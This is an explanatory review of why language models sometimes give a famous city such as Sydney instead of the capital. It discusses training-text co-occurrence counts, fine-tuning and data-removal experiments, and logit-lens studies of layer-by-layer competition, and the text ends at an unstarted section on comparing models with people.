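# Why language models name a better-known city instead of the capital

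## The error and the ideas needed to study it

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Given the words "The capital of Australia is", it assigns a probability to every possible next word. Canberra should get the highest probability, but in some models Sydney does. Giving Toronto instead of Ottawa, Chicago instead of Springfield, or Seattle instead of Olympia is the same kind of error. In each case, the wrong city is in the right country or state and is better known than the capital. Models make similar errors about other facts. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It gave Google as the owner of Bell Labs, where their answer key had Nokia, and Tokyo instead of Kyoto as the city where Yutaka Abe died.

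Some of the familiar examples are illustrations, not recorded model outputs. Kang and Choi call their picture of a model answering Toronto "hypothetical", and Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, use Seattle and Olympia in a diagram to explain a method for getting more factual answers. *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) includes a real error, in the written reasoning of a small DeepSeek model asked which city the Sydney Opera House is in. The reasoning contains the phrase "Sydney, which is the capital" partway through, before the model settles on Petersham, a suburb.

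Even very small models can name Australia's capital correctly. In an example from *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026), Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which has half a billion parameters, answers Canberra. A version with further training also answers Canberra, but wrongly adds that it is the largest city in Australia, with over 3 million people. This reverses the usual mistake of taking the largest city for the capital, though a single output proves little. Size does seem to help. In *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* (Hu, Lepori and Franke, 2025), the smallest model tested, GPT-2, favoured the bigger city, while the largest, Llama-3.1 405B, favoured the capital.

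France is a poor test for this error because Paris is both the capital and the most famous French city. A model that has learned the fact and a model that simply names the most famous city give the same answer. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) separate exact recall from plain guessing and from shortcuts, such as assuming that a person with a Swedish-sounding name was born in Sweden. They re-examined 1,209 facts that the older model GPT-2 XL completes correctly, a set that other researchers had used to study recall. They judged that 510 of the answers probably rested on shortcuts, and that 365 concerned facts too obscure for the model to have memorised. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence of how the model produced it, and countries whose capital is not their most famous city are more informative.

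### What counts as a salient competitor

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object: Australia, capital, Canberra. In those terms, a salient competitor is a well-known entity that meets three conditions:

1. It is the right type of thing for the question (a city, if the question asks for a city).
2. It has a link to the subject.
3. It is the wrong object for the relation.

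Sydney meets all three conditions. A random wrong city, such as Omaha, fails the second. Scoring Canberra above Omaha is weak evidence that a model knows the capital. If a model answers Omaha, it is making a different kind of error.

A model may also name the capital of a neighbouring country, such as Wellington, New Zealand's capital, when asked for the capital of Australia. This suggests that the model kept the relation "capital of" and lost the subject, Australia, whereas an answer of Sydney suggests the opposite. Washington as an answer for Canada is harder to classify, because so much writing about Canada mentions Washington. Whether it counts as a city linked to Canada depends on how one measures the link.

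A former capital can count as a better-known city that is not the capital, but it can be a poor test item. Lagos, for example, is Nigeria's largest city and stopped being the capital in 1991. Many older texts still say it is the capital, so a model that answers Lagos may be repeating a sentence that was true when it was written, rather than choosing the city because it is well known.

Some studies define the rival answer more loosely. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) compares the correct answer with its strongest alternative, the wrong word or word-piece with the highest final score. For the Australian question that might well be Sydney, but the definition doesn't require it to be famous or even Australian. Some of the paper's tests also use decoys drawn from the answers to other questions about the same relation. For a capital question, those would be other countries'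 capitals, such as Wellington, rather than Sydney. Results about strongest alternatives or decoys are only indirect evidence about the Sydney error.

### Four meanings of "prominent"

"Better known" sounds like one property. The studies measure at least four, and they do not all measure the same one.

Population is the simplest measure of how well known a city is. Hu and colleagues compiled 62 items covering 22 countries and 40 US states. In 42 of them, the wrong answer is the most populous city, such as Chicago in Illinois. The other 20 are for contrast and use a wrong answer that should compete less with the capital, such as Marseille for France. Population figures are public and don't depend on any model, but models train on text, not census tables, so population can affect their answers only through what people write.

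Another measure is how often the name appears in text, which Ruscio and Thompson estimate from a sample of Wikipedia articles. Many American states have a town called Springfield, however, so a raw count of the word includes mentions of all of them, not just the capital of Illinois. Saynova and colleagues measure a fact's popularity by Wikipedia page views, which reflect what readers look up and serve as a proxy for what the training text contains.

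Kang and Choi look instead at the co-occurrence count, the number of training documents in which the subject and the candidate answer both appear. They could count in the model's own training text because GPT-J was trained on the Pile, an 800-gigabyte public collection. This count is closer to a measure of the link between Australia and Sydney than either word's overall frequency is. It is still crude, because two words can appear in the same long document without being related, and a very common word will share documents with nearly everything. So Kang and Choi also try a version that divides out the candidate's overall frequency.

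The last measure is computed from the model's own embeddings, the lists of numbers it stores for words and word-pieces. Multiplying two embeddings entry by entry and adding up the products gives a rough score for how strongly the model associates them. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, computed this score for wrong answers from three models. In the cases where the correct answer was detectable inside the model but the model still gave a wrong one, the subject's association with the wrong answer averaged 1.69, against 1.17 for the right one. A higher score for the wrong answer is what we would expect if association drives the error. But the models had already chosen these wrong answers, so somewhat higher scores for them are unsurprising. The score also uses only the embeddings, before any of the model's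 layers have run.

Sydney probably beats Canberra on all four measures, so it is a good example of the error but doesn't help much in separating the measures' effects. If errors rise with population, the cause may be co-occurrence, and an apparent effect of co-occurrence may likewise be due to population. A result about one kind of prominence applies to the others only to the extent that they are correlated.

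### How a model scores two cities

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a few facts about how a transformer computes are enough to follow the experiments. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives a full account of how transformers work.

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each, called its embedding. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from earlier token positions to later ones, which is how information about "Australia" reaches the final word, "is", where the model predicts the answer. The other part, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on one position at a time, and many researchers think it supplies much of the stored factual knowledge.

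Both parts add their output to the vector already there. The running total at each position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the original embedding and the output of every layer so far. Each term stays in the sum unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

After the last layer, the model compares the residual stream at the final position with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary, which gives each token a number called its logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. Because the residual stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum, apart from a rescaling step just before the comparison. Researchers can therefore estimate how much one attention unit or one MLP added to Canberra's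 logit and how much it added to Sydney's.

The number to watch is the margin: the correct answer's logit minus the rival's. When one token's probability is divided by another's, the total in the softmax cancels, which leaves

probability of Canberra ÷ probability of Sydney = e^(Canberra's logit − Sydney's logit).

The margin is the logarithm of the odds between the two cities, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) notes for the same quantity in a different task. It also equals the difference between the two cities' log probabilities, the form Hu and colleagues use.

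This example uses invented logits and assumes that only three tokens are possible. A single component of the model adds 2.0 to the logit for Canberra and 0.3 to the logit for Sydney.

| City | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 14.0 | 78.6% | 14.3 | 44.3% |
| Canberra | 12.5 | 17.5% | 14.5 | 54.1% |
| Melbourne | 11.0 | 3.9% | 11.0 | 1.6% |

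Before the change, Canberra's margin over Sydney is 12.5 − 14.0 = −1.5. Raising e to that power gives 0.22, so Sydney is about 4.5 times as likely as Canberra. Melbourne takes a little probability from both but doesn't change that ratio. The model answers Sydney every time if it always outputs its top token, and answers Canberra roughly one time in six if it samples in proportion to probability. After the change, the margin is +0.2, so Canberra becomes the top answer, with odds of 1.2 to 1 over Sydney.

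The component raised the margin by 1.7 and Canberra's probability by 37 percentage points. If the margin had started at +5 and the two cities were the only possible answers, the same change would have raised Canberra's probability from 99.3% to only 99.9%. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn that probabilities depend exponentially on logits, so equal changes in logits can produce large or negligible changes in probability, depending on the starting point. This is a good reason to measure effects as changes in the margin.

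A city's name may take more than one token, in which case studies usually compare only the first token of each name. This may lose little useful information. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue* (which shares its title with Ruscio and Thompson's paper), measured Llama-3.1 8B's uncertainty at each token of its answers to trivia questions. Uncertainty at the first token alone separated right answers from wrong ones nearly as well as average uncertainty over the whole answer.

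### Three routes to the same wrong answer

A margin of −1.5 means that Canberra lost. Three rather different histories could lie behind it.

A model may name the wrong city because it never learned the capital. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested for missing facts in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* by giving models the Wikipedia passage each fact came from, cut off just before the answer. They counted a fact as encoded if the model completed the passage correctly in more than half of its gradable attempts, or answered correctly that often when the last sentence was rewritten as a question. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of 2,150 facts. Missing knowledge is therefore an unlikely explanation when a large recent model gets Australia's capital wrong, though it is still quite plausible when a tiny model gets the capital of a small state wrong.

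The model may also have learned the fact but be unable to recall it when asked. The same frontier models could not recall 25–33% of the facts when they had to answer without reasoning first. The test was strict, since a model had to answer four questions correctly for each fact, including two that asked for the subject given the object. Many of the facts were also obscure, so these percentages don't measure how often models fail to recall capitals.

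In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) isolate this cause with invented countries. They trained two copies of a small model on the same 1,000 new facts, all in the form "The capital of X is Y." One copy had earlier been trained on other facts in five different phrasings, the other only on plain statements. Both then completed the plain statement almost perfectly, so both had learned the facts. But given "- Capital of X:" instead, the copy trained on varied phrasings was right 97.7% of the time and the other was never right. Invented countries have no famous city like Sydney, so the experiment shows that retrieval can fail without a competing answer. It doesn't show how often such failures lead a model to name a famous city instead of the capital.

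The remaining possibility is that the model retrieved Canberra but scored Sydney higher. Ruscio and Thompson check for this by testing whether the correct token is decodable from the middle layers, ahead of its decoys, and then whether it ranks first at the end. In a substantial fraction of failures, it is decodable but does not end up first. Yu and colleagues similarly distinguish errors where the early layers supply too little information about the subject from errors where later attention fails to select the right attribute. Their first category includes errors on facts the model never learned and on facts it learned but did not retrieve.

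Showing that an error can be fixed does not necessarily show which of these caused it. Sok and colleagues gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. Among answers of two or more tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model, while random first tokens made accuracy worse. So a model that answers wrongly can often complete the right answer once given its start. But the start of "Canberra" rules out Sydney whether the model had ranked Canberra a close second or far down the list, and it also gives away part of the answer. The correct token's rank before the hint is more informative. The hint fixed about two-thirds of the errors in which that token had been the model's second to fifth choice, and under a third of those in which it had ranked below the top thousand.

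## Comparing answers with word counts in the training text

Sydney may appear with Australia in more text than Canberra does. If a model has learned that association better than it has learned which city is the capital, it will answer Sydney. Anyone with access to the training text can check this by counting how often each city appears with Australia. Kang and Choi made this kind of count for GPT-J and three smaller models, and later papers still cite their paper for the idea.

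In Kang and Choi's hypothetical illustration of a model answering Toronto, Canada appears in 246 documents with Toronto and only 19 with Ottawa. These numbers aren't measurements. They probably come from a real failure described later in the paper, in which GPT-J gave London (246 shared documents) instead of Detroit (19) as the birthplace of Tim Mitchell. A collection as large as the Pile must hold far more than 19 documents that mention both Canada and Ottawa. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, still cite the example as something that language models do.

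### What Kang and Choi counted

The facts came from LAMA, a widely used test set that turns each fact into a sentence with the answer missing, such as "The capital of Canada is". It covers 41 relations, from capitals to the instruments that musicians play. Kang and Choi kept the facts whose answer is a single entry in every model's vocabulary, and set aside 20,662 for further training and 8,856 for testing. Only 141 of the test facts have the form "The capital of X is Y", so the results are evidence about factual recall in general, but only weak evidence about capitals.

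The models were GPT-J and three sizes of GPT-Neo (125 million to 2.7 billion parameters), all trained on the Pile. Kang and Choi divided each candidate's co-occurrence count by the number of documents containing the subject. A result of 0.5 means half the documents mentioning the subject also mention the candidate.

A model's top prediction after "The capital of Canada is" may be a word like "the" or "a", which isn't an answer. Kang and Choi therefore also scored the models on restricted lists of candidates. The tightest list for a relation contains only words that are the right answer for some subject under that relation. For capitals, a big city is on the list only if it is the capital of something else in the data. The LAMA data used here has 471 capital facts, more than twice the number of countries, so the list could include Toronto as the capital of Ontario and Sydney as the capital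 of New South Wales.

### How well counts predict answers

Kang and Choi first tried answering the questions without a language model. With the narrowest candidate lists, a rule that picks the candidate appearing in the most documents with the subject gets about 60% of the facts right, roughly as many as GPT-J. So a respectable score on this kind of test doesn't require much knowledge of the relation. Following the counts is also usually a good strategy, so we should expect training to encourage it.

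Some researchers now use the same regularity to make models more accurate. The method in *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) rewards a model during training for sentences whose subject and object often appear close together in Wikipedia. It ignores the relation between them, so "Sydney is the capital of Australia" would get the same score as any other sentence linking Sydney and Australia, presumably a high one.

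GPT-J gets about as many facts right as the counting rule, but it can't be following the rule. If it always chose the candidate with the highest count, each of its wrong answers would have a higher count than the correct one (ties aside). Kang and Choi found this in only 38% of GPT-J's failures. In the other 62%, the correct answer appeared with the subject in at least as many documents as the wrong answer did.

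Counts predict which facts a model gets right. In all four models, accuracy fell steadily as the correct answer's share of the subject's documents fell. The same was true of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a subset of the questions, although there the Pile was only a stand-in for training text that OpenAI has not published. A later study of OLMo, a model with public training text, found a similar pattern. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports a strong link between a fact's frequency and the chance of correct recall, which appears early in training and grows. According to *LMEnt* (2025), frequency doesn't fully explain which facts models learn and forget. It may also matter whether a text names both entities outright. A count of matching words misses a passage about Canberra that only calls it "the nation's capital".

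The evidence so far doesn't show whether a well-known wrong answer contributes to the errors. A model could do badly on rare facts just because it has seen them rarely, whether or not some wrong answer is common. To show that Sydney's prominence leads models to name it instead of Canberra, one has to look at which wrong answers they give.

### When almost any mistake counts as bias

Kang and Choi list five of GPT-J's failures, and all five fit their explanation. The model said Yutaka Abe died in Tokyo, which appears with his name in 43 documents. Kyoto, the correct answer, appears with it in 14. The model also gave France (3,420) instead of Belgium (87) as the country where the film *La Promesse* was made, and Israel (254) instead of Ethiopia (129) as the location of Were Ilu. For Bell Labs, it answered Google (5,167) instead of Nokia (1,744).

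They call a failure biased if the wrong answer has a higher count than the correct one. The table groups GPT-J's failures by how often the correct answer appears in documents that mention the subject.

| Correct answer's mean share of the subject's documents | Wrong answer's mean share | Failures that count as biased |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.42 | 0% |
| 0.72 | 0.38 | 15% |
| 0.37 | 0.37 | 42% |
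| 0.18 | 0.31 | 56% |
| 0.09 | 0.29 | 70% |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 78% |
| 0.02 | 0.26 | 85% |
| 0.01 | 0.26 | 95% |

Kang and Choi conclude that the bias is a bigger problem for rare facts, but a good part of the rise from 0% to 95% follows from how biased failures are counted. In the top row, the correct answer appears in every document that mentions the subject. No wrong answer can appear in more of them, so no failure in that row can count as biased. In the bottom row, the correct answer appears in only about one in a hundred of these documents, so a wrong answer can easily appear in more.

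Suppose a relation has n candidates and the correct one ranks r-th by count. Then r − 1 of the n − 1 wrong candidates have a higher count. A model that picked among the wrong candidates blindly, with no interest in counts whatever, would produce "biased" failures at a rate of

(r − 1) ÷ (n − 1).

In an invented example with 101 candidates, the rate is 0% when the correct answer ranks first and 95% when it ranks 96th. A blind guesser could therefore produce the same two extremes as GPT-J, so GPT-J's 95% is hard to interpret without the rate for blind guessing on the same questions.

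*Right Number, Wrong State* (2026) describes a similar problem with a different error, in which a model asked about one US state's policy gives another state's figure. If every wrong answer that matches some other state's figure counts as a mix-up, Claude makes 37 and GPT makes 47. Under a stricter rule, the numbers drop to 10 and 25. Many of the apparent mix-ups were old figures for the right state. One of Claude's answers for Oklahoma, 41%, is Iowa's current figure, but it was also Oklahoma's in 2018.

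Kang and Choi could reply in part by pointing to the middle column of the table. Even where the correct answer is very rare, GPT-J's wrong answers appear in 26% of the subject's documents on average. Blind guessing should give a much lower average, because most candidates on a long list of cities or companies presumably share few documents with any particular subject. GPT-J seems to be choosing words somehow connected with the subject.

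This reply has limits, because the standard deviation around that 0.26 is about 0.30, so many of the wrong answers must have had a much weaker connection. A model that favored common names, such as France and London, would also beat blind guessing. And the middle column falls only from 0.42 to 0.26, while the correct answer's share falls from 1.00 to 0.01. So as the facts became rarer, the correct answers became easier to beat because their own share fell, not because GPT-J chose more strongly associated words.

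A better test compares the model's errors with chance. Wang and Bagci (2026) did this in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*. They deliberately damaged eight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters by adding noise, deleting parts or compressing them, then checked which answers survived. When a damaged model named the wrong capital, that capital was more frequent than the right one in 62–100% of cases. This figure has the same weakness as Kang and Choi's, because the models lost rare capitals first and most other capitals are more frequent than a rare one. Their multiple-choice result is more convincing, because the most frequent wrong option accounted for 48–62% of the errors, compared with 33% expected by chance.

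Wang and Bagci also separated the effect of the country's frequency from that of its capital, using counts from Dolma, a public collection of training text. Capitals with common names survived damage better even among countries of similar frequency, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.70 across the models. The country's own frequency made little difference once they held the capital's constant. So the model may favour common names as such, and other researchers have looked for this preference in the final scores. However, Wang and Bagci counted only the capitals of other countries as wrong capitals, so their count would not have included an answer of Sydney.

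### Training on facts with low counts

If high counts mislead a model, training it on facts where the counts are low might help. Kang and Choi tried this by fine-tuning, or continuing to train a finished model on a smaller set of examples.

Ordinary fine-tuning on all 20,662 facts raised accuracy on the test facts considerably and nearly closed the gap between small and large models. Accuracy was still lower on rare facts than on common ones. Even when a fact was in the fine-tuning set, the models had trouble learning the answer if it rarely appeared with the subject in the Pile.

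For the filtered version, Kang and Choi dropped from each relation the 10%, 30% or 50% of facts whose correct answers had the highest shares. For comparison, they trained other copies after dropping the same number of facts at random. With half the facts dropped, the filtered copy of GPT-J did better than the random copy on the rare facts in the original fine-tuning set and worse on the common ones. On the test facts, which neither copy had seen, they did about equally well.

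The gain on rare facts is less impressive than it sounds, because filtering by count removes common facts and leaves the rare ones, whereas random filtering removes about half of each. The count-filtered copy had therefore been trained on more of the rare questions it was tested on and fewer of the common ones, which also explains its losses on common facts. The method helped GPT-J memorise particular answers, but there is no sign that it made the model rely less on counts. Fine-tuning on "The capital of Australia is Canberra" might well correct the answer for Australia, but these results give no reason to expect that it would also correct the answer for Illinois.

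### Changing what the model reads

Counting can't establish that the counts cause anything. For that, someone has to change the text and train a model on the result.

Zhang and colleagues did so with 20 invented countries, each with an invented capital that is famous for some animal. They wrote up the facts in two ways and fine-tuned separate copies of Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 7B on each. The Narrative text states each fact directly in about ten wordings, such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton." The Referencing text only implies the fact. One kind of passage gives each of several cities a colour, with Copperton in green, and then says that the capital of Andoria is coloured in green. Because the passage names several cities, Copperton isn't the only one that appears with Andoria.

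Both kinds of text taught the models to answer the plain question with 95–100% accuracy, but the results differed on almost everything else. After training on the Narrative text, the models gave Copperton almost the same probability after "The capital city of Andoria is not" as after "The capital city of Andoria is". After training on the Referencing text, the word "not" made the capital roughly 5 to 30 times less likely, depending on the model. Naming the animal that Andoria's capital is famous for requires combining two facts. Llama 3 8B did this 92.5% of the time after the Referencing text and 38.8% of the time after the Narrative text.

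So a model can answer a capital question correctly from an association that isn't affected by the word "not". Such an association would probably give wrong answers when a country has a more famous city, but the experiment doesn't test this, because Copperton is the only city that the Narrative text links with Andoria. The negation test is also hard for a model that has just trained repeatedly on a few sentence patterns, none of which contains "not". The model may have learned to complete those patterns, and this may be unlike what it learned from billions of ordinary documents. Zhang and colleagues limit their claims to fine-tuning.

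They also tried to repair the damage without rewriting the text. The narrow associations seemed to depend mainly on changes in the middle layers, and the more flexible knowledge on changes in the lowest third. They therefore trained on the Narrative text, undid the changes in the upper two-thirds of the layers, and trained again. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the two-fact questions rose from 38.8% to 51.2%, still far below its accuracy after training on the Referencing text.

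Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, removed text on a much larger scale. To test whether facts learned in English carry over to Persian, they took a small English model with 572 million parameters and continued its training on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, after deleting sentences related to 500 chosen facts. The model then picked each answer from five options.

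This study is useful here because of its wrong options. In the hard version, the wrong options for a capital include the country's largest non-capital cities, cities that people commonly mistake for the capital, neighbouring capitals and names with similar spellings. In the easy version, they are random answers to other questions about the same relation.

| Persian text used in training | Share of text removed | Accuracy in Persian, hard options | Accuracy in Persian, random options |
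|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | none | 46.6% | 61.6% |
| Without sentences containing both subject and correct answer | 0.61% | 40.0% | 54.2% |
| Without any sentence naming the subject | 8.50% | 32.4% | 42.4% |
| Sentences naming the subject replaced with neutral ones | 8.09% | 28.0% | 35.2% |
| Without a random set of irrelevant sentences | 7.79% | 47.2% | 61.4% |
| No Persian training at all | – | 26.0% | 31.4% |

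Removing the sentences that mention a subject and its answer together, well under 1% of the text, lowered accuracy on the hard options by 6.6 points, while removing over ten times as much irrelevant text did not lower it. These sentences therefore contribute to recall, but they aren't the only source, since removing every sentence about the subject lowered accuracy much further. Oji and colleagues suspect that models also learn links between words in neighbouring sentences, which offers some support for Kang and Choi's decision to count whole documents.

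The neutral sentences repeated the subject's name without adding useful information about it. They made accuracy slightly worse on these tests, though the result reversed when the researchers phrased the tests as questions. Repeating a name evidently does little to make up for missing facts about it.

The model trained on the complete Persian text also scored 14 to 15 points lower with related wrong options than with random ones, in both English and Persian. This fits the idea that a prominent alternative draws answers away from the capital. But the scores cover 20 relations and combine all the kinds of wrong option, so they don't show how often the model chose the largest city.

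In this study, the researchers deleted every appearance of certain subjects from the Persian training text. Among facts that the model got right in English, its accuracy in Persian still rose with the number of times the subject had appeared in the Persian text before the deletion. Oji and colleagues' explanation is that subjects prominent in Persian tend to be prominent in English too. A count can therefore predict accuracy without causing it, and this may also be true of Kang and Choi's correlations.

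Neither of these experiments tests the Sydney explanation directly. Zhang and colleagues included no rival to the capital, and Oji and colleagues deleted evidence for the correct answer. A direct test would leave every statement about Canberra alone and add or remove text that links Sydney with Australia. If the model's answer changed, the amount of that text would be the cause. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) comes closer because it varies how often entities appear in the training text, but it studies comparisons between entities, such as which of two countries is larger. Frequency is a useful shortcut there too, because larger countries get more mentions in the training text of OLMo-2-13B, with a correlation of 0.62 between the logarithms of area and mentions.

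### How often current models get capitals wrong

For national capitals, the error is now rare in the largest models, but this is an inference from results on smaller models and on other questions. There seems to be no published count of how often the largest models of 2026 give answers such as Sydney for the capital of Australia.

The closest figure to an error rate comes from *Memory vs. Context*, in which Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Given a plain prompt such as "The capital of Hungary is", models with about 1.4 billion parameters or more recalled at least 85% of the capitals of 218 countries and territories, so each missed at most about 33. Better-known cities can account for only some of these misses, which also include capitals of the wrong country and answers that name no city. Much larger models presumably do better.

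*From Architecture to Output* (2026), a study of wrong answers, first tested three models, the largest with 120 billion parameters, on factual questions written for the study. These produced at most one usable error, so the researchers switched to SimpleQA, a much harder set of questions. The original questions may not have been about capitals. *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (2025) tested whether five models could judge which of the world's big cities are capitals, where calling Sydney a capital would count as a mistake. The models' F1 scores, which penalise both missed capitals and false ones, ranged from 0.60 to 0.95, so at least one model was still quite bad at this.

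The influence of frequency may also be fading. Fouilhé and colleagues gave models a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for the capital. Many of the models still gave the true capital more often for frequently mentioned countries, but Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B did not. The researchers suggest that models with enough training store even rare facts securely, or that their own frequency estimates don't match Qwen's training text. Another possible explanation is that, with the standard wording, these two models gave the true capital 0% and 2% of the time, which leaves almost no variation for frequency to explain.

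These figures cover countries, and the results could easily be worse for US states, where the capital is often not the biggest city. Compression may also bring errors back. In all eight of Wang and Bagci's models, the capitals of well-known countries had among the largest margins of any task and outlasted nearly everything else as the damage increased. The capitals that disappeared were mostly those that rarely appear in text with their country. This error is more likely in a small or heavily compressed model than in a full-sized one.

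## Following the two cities through a model's layers, and comparing models with people

Word counts can link a model's training text to its final answers, but they don't show what happens in between. Because every layer adds to the same residual stream, researchers can also check which city is ahead partway through the model. If Chicago leads Springfield in the middle layers but trails at the end, Chicago competed strongly even though the model answered correctly.

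The most direct study of this is by Hu and colleagues, and it has two versions. The earlier one, *Linking forward-pass dynamics in Transformers and real-time human processing* (Hu, Lepori and Franke, 2025), tests three Llama-2 models on 42 capital questions, covering 11 countries and 31 US states. The later version adds the 20 contrast items, such as France, and extends the tests to 18 language models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to Llama-3.1 with 405 billion. Hu and colleagues chose base models, which are trained only to predict text, because further training can shift probability towards words that are a matter of style rather than part of an answer.

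The researchers picked the 42 competitors by hand and may not always have chosen the biggest city. One example in their materials uses Marrakesh as the competitor for Morocco, although Casablanca is bigger. The margin compares only two cities, so in a case like this it could miss the most important rival.

### Reading an answer before the last layer

The logit lens, which a pseudonymous blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the model's final scoring step to an earlier layer:

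logits at layer ℓ = Norm(h_ℓ) × W_U.

Here h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ, Norm is the model's final rescaling step, and W_U is the table of token vectors. At the last layer, the formula gives the model's actual output. At layer 15 of 32, it gives the output the model would produce if the remaining 17 layers added nothing.

The logit lens needs no training, but it assumes that a middle layer stores information in the form the final step uses, and early layers often don't. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) tried the lens on early layers and found that the top-ranked token usually came from outside the 1,000 most common ones. They think this is mostly noise, because the lens can't decode these layers and most of the vocabulary lies outside the top 1,000.

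The tuned lens adds a correction. For each layer, researchers fit a matrix A_ℓ and a vector b_ℓ, and then apply the logit lens to the corrected vector:

tuned lens(h_ℓ) = logit lens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ).

They fit the correction on ordinary text, choosing the values that bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. This makes early layers much easier to read and can reveal information that the logit lens misses, but the model may not have used that information yet. If the tuned lens ranks Springfield first at layer 10, we know only that layer 10 contains enough information for a simple correction to predict Springfield.

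Hu and colleagues use the logit lens for their main results.

### Change of mind and time to decision

At every layer, the lens gives a logit for each of the two cities, and therefore a margin. Here are invented margins for a model with six layers:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin of Springfield over Chicago | −0.5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Hu and colleagues' "change of mind" measure is the competitor's largest lead, or zero if the competitor never leads. Here it is 2.0, at layer 2, where the lens makes Chicago about 7.4 times as likely as Springfield.

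"Time to decision" is the first layer from which the correct answer stays ahead, which is layer 4 here. If Springfield had led at layer 2 and fallen behind at layer 3, the time to decision would still be layer 4.

The printed formula for time to decision mistakenly takes a maximum where the description needs a minimum. In the example, Springfield stays ahead from layer 4 onwards, and therefore also from layers 5 and 6 onwards. The time to decision should be the smallest of these numbers, 4, but the formula gives the largest, 6. This looks like a slip in the notation, because the largest would be the last layer for every question the model gets right, and the measure couldn't distinguish those questions from one another.

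"Change of mind" is also a slightly misleading name, because a model in which Chicago leads at every layer can score very high on it. Such a model has no "time to decision" value. Both measures can be interpreted only alongside the model's final answer.

The earlier version of the paper summarises the same curve differently. It separately adds up the margins below zero (3.5 in the example) and above zero (3.0), and finds the biggest single rise (from layer 3 to layer 4). Unlike the peak alone, the sums distinguish a competitor that leads in most layers from one that leads in a single layer.

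Raw layer numbers are hard to compare across the 18 models, which have between 12 and 126 layers. Layer 60 is three-quarters of the way through Llama-2 70B but just under halfway through Llama-3.1 405B.

### Three patterns

The curves for the competitor items come in three kinds:

| Model | Parameters | Middle layers | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | Competitor ahead | Competitor ahead |
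| OLMo-2 13B | 13 billion | Competitor ahead | Capital ahead |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 405 billion | Capital ahead | Capital ahead |

OLMo-2 13B's final answers give little sign that the bigger city was a problem, yet the lens shows that city ahead of the capital in some of the layers. *DoLa* assumes much the same order of events in its diagram of Seattle and Olympia. We can't tell from GPT-2's curve whether the model never learned the capital or learned it but failed to retrieve it, because the curve would look the same in either case.

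The models in the table differ in training data as well as size. Llama-3.1 405B trained on more than 15 trillion tokens and OLMo-2 13B on 5 trillion, while GPT-2 had only 40 gigabytes of text. In the earlier version of the study, Llama-2 7B, 13B and 70B all had the competitor ahead in the middle layers and the capital ahead at the end. So 70 billion parameters were not enough to remove the competitor's early lead, at least in a model trained on 2 trillion tokens. Training on more text may matter as much as adding parameters.

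These are also patterns over a group of questions. An average curve can dip below zero because the competitor leads by a little on most questions or by a lot on a few. The two cases would need different explanations, since a handful of very famous cities could produce the second.

Hu and colleagues found the same pattern in tasks besides naming capitals. Models tended to favour a wrong answer at first on the questions where people would be expected to feel torn. But in a task that asked for an animal's category, with "fish" as the tempting answer for a whale, the three Llama-2 models showed much less competition from the tempting answer than they did for capitals.

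A late switch from Chicago to Springfield could happen because later layers add to Springfield or because they take away from Chicago. The earlier version has a measure for this. If a layer adds a to the capital's logit and b to the competitor's, then

boost = [(a − b) + (|a| − |b|)] ÷ √2.

If a layer adds 2.0 to Springfield and 0.3 to Chicago, the margin rises by 1.7 and the boost is 2.4. If a layer instead subtracts 0.3 from Springfield and 2.0 from Chicago, the margin also rises by 1.7, but the boost is zero because the layer worked by lowering Chicago. Hu and colleagues report that they saw no layers of this second kind. The later layers of Llama-2 seem to help the capital by raising its score.

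I would be a bit careful with that result.

Adding the same amount to every token's logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary. If the layer that added 2.0 to Springfield and 0.3 to Chicago also added 1.0 to a typical token, it lowered Chicago relative to that token. Whether a layer boosts one city or suppresses the other therefore depends partly on what we compare them with. The change in the margin between the two cities doesn't depend on that choice.

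### Do the layers predict what people do?

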